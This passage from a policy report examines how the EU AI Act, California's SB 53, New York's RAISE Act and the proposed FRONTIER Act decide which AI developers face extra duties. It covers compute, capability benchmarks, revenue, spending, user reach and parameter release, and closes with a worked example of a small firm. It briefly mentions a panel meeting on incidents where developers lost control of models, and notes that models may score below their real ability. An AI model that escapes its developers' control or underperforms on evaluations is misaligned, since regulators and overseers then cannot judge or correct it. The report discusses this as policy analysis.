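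An alert needs the support of a majority of the members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. This protects companies from one expert's mistake, but it also means persuading as many as 31 people, often with only public evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the member leading a task ask for a company's confidential information if a third of the panel agrees, but the AI Office can refuse. The regulation provides for paying experts only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an expert who investigates an unknown model on their own initiative would seem to do so unpaid, which is a poor arrangement for finding models the AI Office has missed.

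The panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts until its own full powers took effect in August 2026. However, the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June that year. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

### Choosing tests that stay informative

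Someone also has to decide which tests show that a model matches the leaders. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggested a method in a study for the Commission's research service. According to the abstract in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, it combines a varied set of existing benchmarks into a simple measure of capability. In its simplest form, such a measure is a weighted sum:

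capability = w₁ × score on test 1 + w₂ × score on test 2 + …

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the combination of scores that best separates the models. It works because models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at programming and science. The Commission could then compare an unfamiliar model with the current leading models without letting any single test decide the result.

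Tests stop being useful as triggers when the best models get nearly everything right. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 97% has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so an examiner can't reliably distinguish it from 99%. Developers can also train on published questions, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them, so a regulator would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. If experts charged $500 per question, 500 new questions a year would cost $250,000.

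Like average loss, a combined score can hide a large gain in one skill. If ten tests count equally, a 40-point gain on one raises the average by only four points. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Commission, therefore proposes using safety benchmarks, which test for potential harms, alongside tests of general capability, though it describes the safety benchmarks as still in development. A regulator worried about software attacks should set a separate limit for that skill instead of relying on the average. A model may also score below its real ability, so a low score is weaker evidence of what it can do than a high one.

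### Testing a model that nobody has declared

If a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone can download the model and test it. A quick test of 200 questions with 2,000-token answers uses 400,000 tokens, which costs $4 at the price of $10 per million tokens assumed earlier. Testing all 80,000 modified Llama models that were on Hugging Face at the end of 2024 would have cost about $320,000. A fuller test of 10,000 questions, with 20,000 tokens of reasoning for each, would cost $2,000 per model, so the regulator could afford to run it on the hundred models that scored highest on the quick test. These figures exclude the cost of staff and of the specialists needed to judge how much a model helps with biology or weapons.

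When a developer only sells access to a model, a regulator can open an account like any other customer. The developer might block the account or refuse some questions, which would hide what the model could do without its safeguards. The Commission can get around this because its new powers include access to models for evaluation, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But it must know that a model exists before it can demand access. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot test it and must rely on employees to report it.

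### Revenue and spending tests

A company's size is much easier to establish than a model's ability. According to Morrison Foerster, California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act both apply their heaviest duties only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, combines revenue with spending on AI development and sets two levels.

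| Rule | Revenue | AI spending | Period | Examples of added duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Over $500 million | No test | Previous calendar year | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Previous 36 months | Publish a framework and have an annual independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Previous 36 months | Undergo assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

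All of these rules apply the size test only to companies whose training compute already makes them frontier developers. The test therefore affects how many duties a frontier developer has, but it doesn't apply to a company that stays below 10^26 FLOP. To use size against evasion, a legislature would have to make size alone enough to trigger duties.

Revenue is easy to check because it appears in accounts and tax returns, but a revenue test can be slow to cover a growing company. Under the state laws, a company that grows from $100 million to $2 billion in revenue during 2027 doesn't become "large" until January 2028. The federal bill would repeat its test every month, so a company with enough revenue that spends $100 million a month on AI development would become large after ten months.

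Companies can hide compute in a particular stage of training more easily than they can hide spending. The bill counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, which would include failed experiments and the training of teacher models. The Commission's compute rules leave both out. However, the bill doesn't list the cost of running models for customers, and companies often use the same chips for that and for development. Suppose a company spends $1.3 billion on chips over three years and has no other development costs. If it attributes a quarter of that to serving customers, its AI spending is $975 million, and it doesn't count as large under the bill. An auditor could check that split against the company's records of chip use.

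### Spending divided among affiliates

All these rules count affiliates together, so a developer can't avoid them by dividing its revenue or spending among subsidiaries. But the bill defines affiliates as entities linked by control "through an intermediary", whether one controls the other or a third controls both. Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. A court would probably resist such an odd result, but Congress could remove the doubt by writing "directly or indirectly".

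Two companies can also cooperate without either controlling the other. A cloud company might pay for a start-up's training in return for a minority stake and the right to use the model. Each would then count only its own spending. New York's ownership disclosures could help expose such arrangements, because privately held large developers must name everyone who owns 5% or more of them. But only developers that accept they are large will file, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. A regulator would do better to require a short ownership statement from every frontier developer.

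### The argument for regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball criticized compute thresholds in 2024. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that rules for frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, with a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development.

One argument for regulating the company is that a single model is an unstable thing to regulate. A rule about the company doesn't depend on deciding where one model ends and the next begins, or how much computation each took. It also gives the company no reason to redesign a model just to keep it below a threshold.

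Many of the risks also come from how a company behaves, such as whether it protects its models from theft, supervises employees and controls the use of unreleased models. Bank regulators supervise a whole bank, including its management and reserves, not just individual loans. A spending trigger would also exempt small companies without an official having to examine their models.

The main objection to a company-based rule is that it exempts small companies. If a firm can reproduce a dangerous ability for a few million dollars, its size is a poor guide to the harm it could enable. A company-based rule works better for the discovery of new dangerous abilities than for their later spread, so a legislature that wants to cover both should keep rules about models alongside it.

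Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a start-up that had spent $3 billion on AI development but hadn't begun selling anything would not count as large, because it would fail the revenue test. Removing that test would close the gap without affecting small firms, which the spending test already excludes. Even then, a developer could rent chips for two runs of 10^26 FLOP for about $360 million, spend $600 million on everything else over three years, and stay just below the spending test's $1 billion threshold.

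State-backed developers may have no revenue and may receive chips, electricity and buildings at below-market prices. Their accounts would then understate their resources, and a foreign government could refuse to disclose those accounts. A legislature could require such support to be counted at market prices, but a regulator would need intelligence about the project to apply that rule.

The AI Act has no trigger based on company size. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a legal summary, discussed rules focused on developers as a possible response to distillation and more efficient training. It also described the Commission as under-resourced, which would be a reason to prefer a trigger based on companies' financial accounts over one that requires testing thousands of models.

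### Counting users

The EU already uses reach, the number of people who use a service, to decide which online platforms and search engines need the most supervision. Its Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot under that law on 31 August 2026.

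The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* announcement relied on user numbers that the companies had declared. ChatGPT's figure was 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). That is three and a half times the threshold, so ChatGPT had probably crossed it well before the designation. The company then had four months to comply with the added duties. These concern risks from the service, such as the spread of illegal content, and don't replace the AI Act's rules on the underlying model.

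Under the AI Act's own reach criterion, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This doesn't automatically mean that the model poses systemic risk, because reach is only one of the criteria in the Act's annex.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that reach creates a different kind of risk from advanced capabilities. A political or cultural bias may hardly matter in one conversation, but the effects can add up when millions of people use the same model, even if it isn't near the frontier. Röttger and colleagues think these harms are almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe. A reach trigger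 is a poor substitute for a compute threshold meant to prevent attacks, since a few people with a dangerous model could carry one out.

It is also unclear whether reach alone can justify a designation. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a popular but mediocre model could argue that its model poses no such risk. Röttger and colleagues point to a recital that treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative ground. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the first such designation would probably be challenged in court.

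Röttger and colleagues propose that providers above certain thresholds report their monthly users to the regulator. This would be easy for a provider with its own website, which already counts its accounts. The reported number is less informative when other businesses build the model into their products. A provider with 9,000 business customers, each serving 10,000 people, could reach 90 million people without meeting the presumption. A provider could also sell through a few resellers and count each as one customer. The reporting rule should therefore require resellers and large business customers to pass on their own user numbers.

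### Releasing the parameters

User counts largely fail as a trigger when a developer publishes its model's parameters, because people can run the model without registering and downloads are a poor measure of use. One company might download a model once and offer it to a million customers, while an automated program might download it a thousand times for testing.

A law could instead make the release the trigger. The FRONTIER Act bill partly does this by listing the release of parameters as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. But the definition covers only frontier models, so a developer could publish a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP without triggering anything.

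A model's release is easy to notice and define, but a rule that applies afterwards comes too late because nobody can recall every copy. The rule would have to require developers to notify the regulator before release. It would still miss stolen models and anonymous uploads, and it would burden thousands of researchers who publish harmless models unless it exempted models that scored below a set level on a quick test.

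### How the triggers apply to one small firm

Suppose a firm with 20 employees and $5 million in annual revenue starts from an open model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a figure its developer has published. The firm distils skills from a stronger open model into this one and fine-tunes the result, using a total of 10^24 FLOP, including the compute needed to generate the stronger model's text. Renting the chips for this costs about $1.8 million, and the firm's total spending on AI over three years is $10 million. The finished model is nearly as capable as the best commercial ones, and the firm publishes its parameters for free.

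The firm's 10^24 FLOP is a quarter of the original model's training compute, below the one-third level at which the Commission usually treats an outsider as a new provider. Together, the two amounts come to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold. The compute rules therefore don't require the firm to notify anyone.

| Trigger | Does it apply to the firm? | When? | Whose information? |
|---|---|---|---|
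| EU designation by ability | Possibly | Probably months after release | Independent testers, the scientific panel and the AI Office |
| US revenue and spending tests | No | Only if the firm also trained a frontier model and became far larger | The firm's accounts |
| AI Act's reach criterion | Not at first | If businesses adopt the model widely | Companies that host the model |
| Digital Services Act | No | Only if the firm ran a hugely popular service | The firm's user numbers |
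| Proposed notice before release | Yes | Before anybody can download the model | The firm |

Designation by ability is the only existing trigger with a realistic chance of covering the firm. Independent testers would probably notice the model's scores within days, and the original model is public, so the AI Office could measure how much the firm's work had improved it. The Commission would then have to show that the improvement was large enough to make the firm a provider. It would also have to show that a model described as "nearly" as good as the leading models matches them, which the firm could dispute.

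Under the AI Act, providers of free, open-source models generally don't have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission might therefore need to designate the model before it could expect the firm to have the records that would best support the designation. It can request information earlier, but the firm may not have written it down.

The firm is far too small to meet the company-size tests. Its revenue is 1% of the $500 million in the state laws, and its spending is 1% of the bill's lower figure. Even if a larger company bought the firm and the buyer's revenue counted, the American rules wouldn't apply to this model, because its total compute is a twentieth of 10^26 operations.

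By the time the Commission designated the model, thousands of people might have copies, and the firm could carry out its new duties only for the version it still controlled. Notice before release is the only measure in the table that would come early enough. The Commission could ask every provider of a general-purpose model, and everyone who publishes a substantially improved version of one, to run a standard set of tests and report the scores before release. The tests would cost about $2,000 in computation, which the firm could easily afford. A dishonest firm might report nothing or report false scores, but once it had published the parameters, anyone could repeat the tests and show that it had broken the rule.
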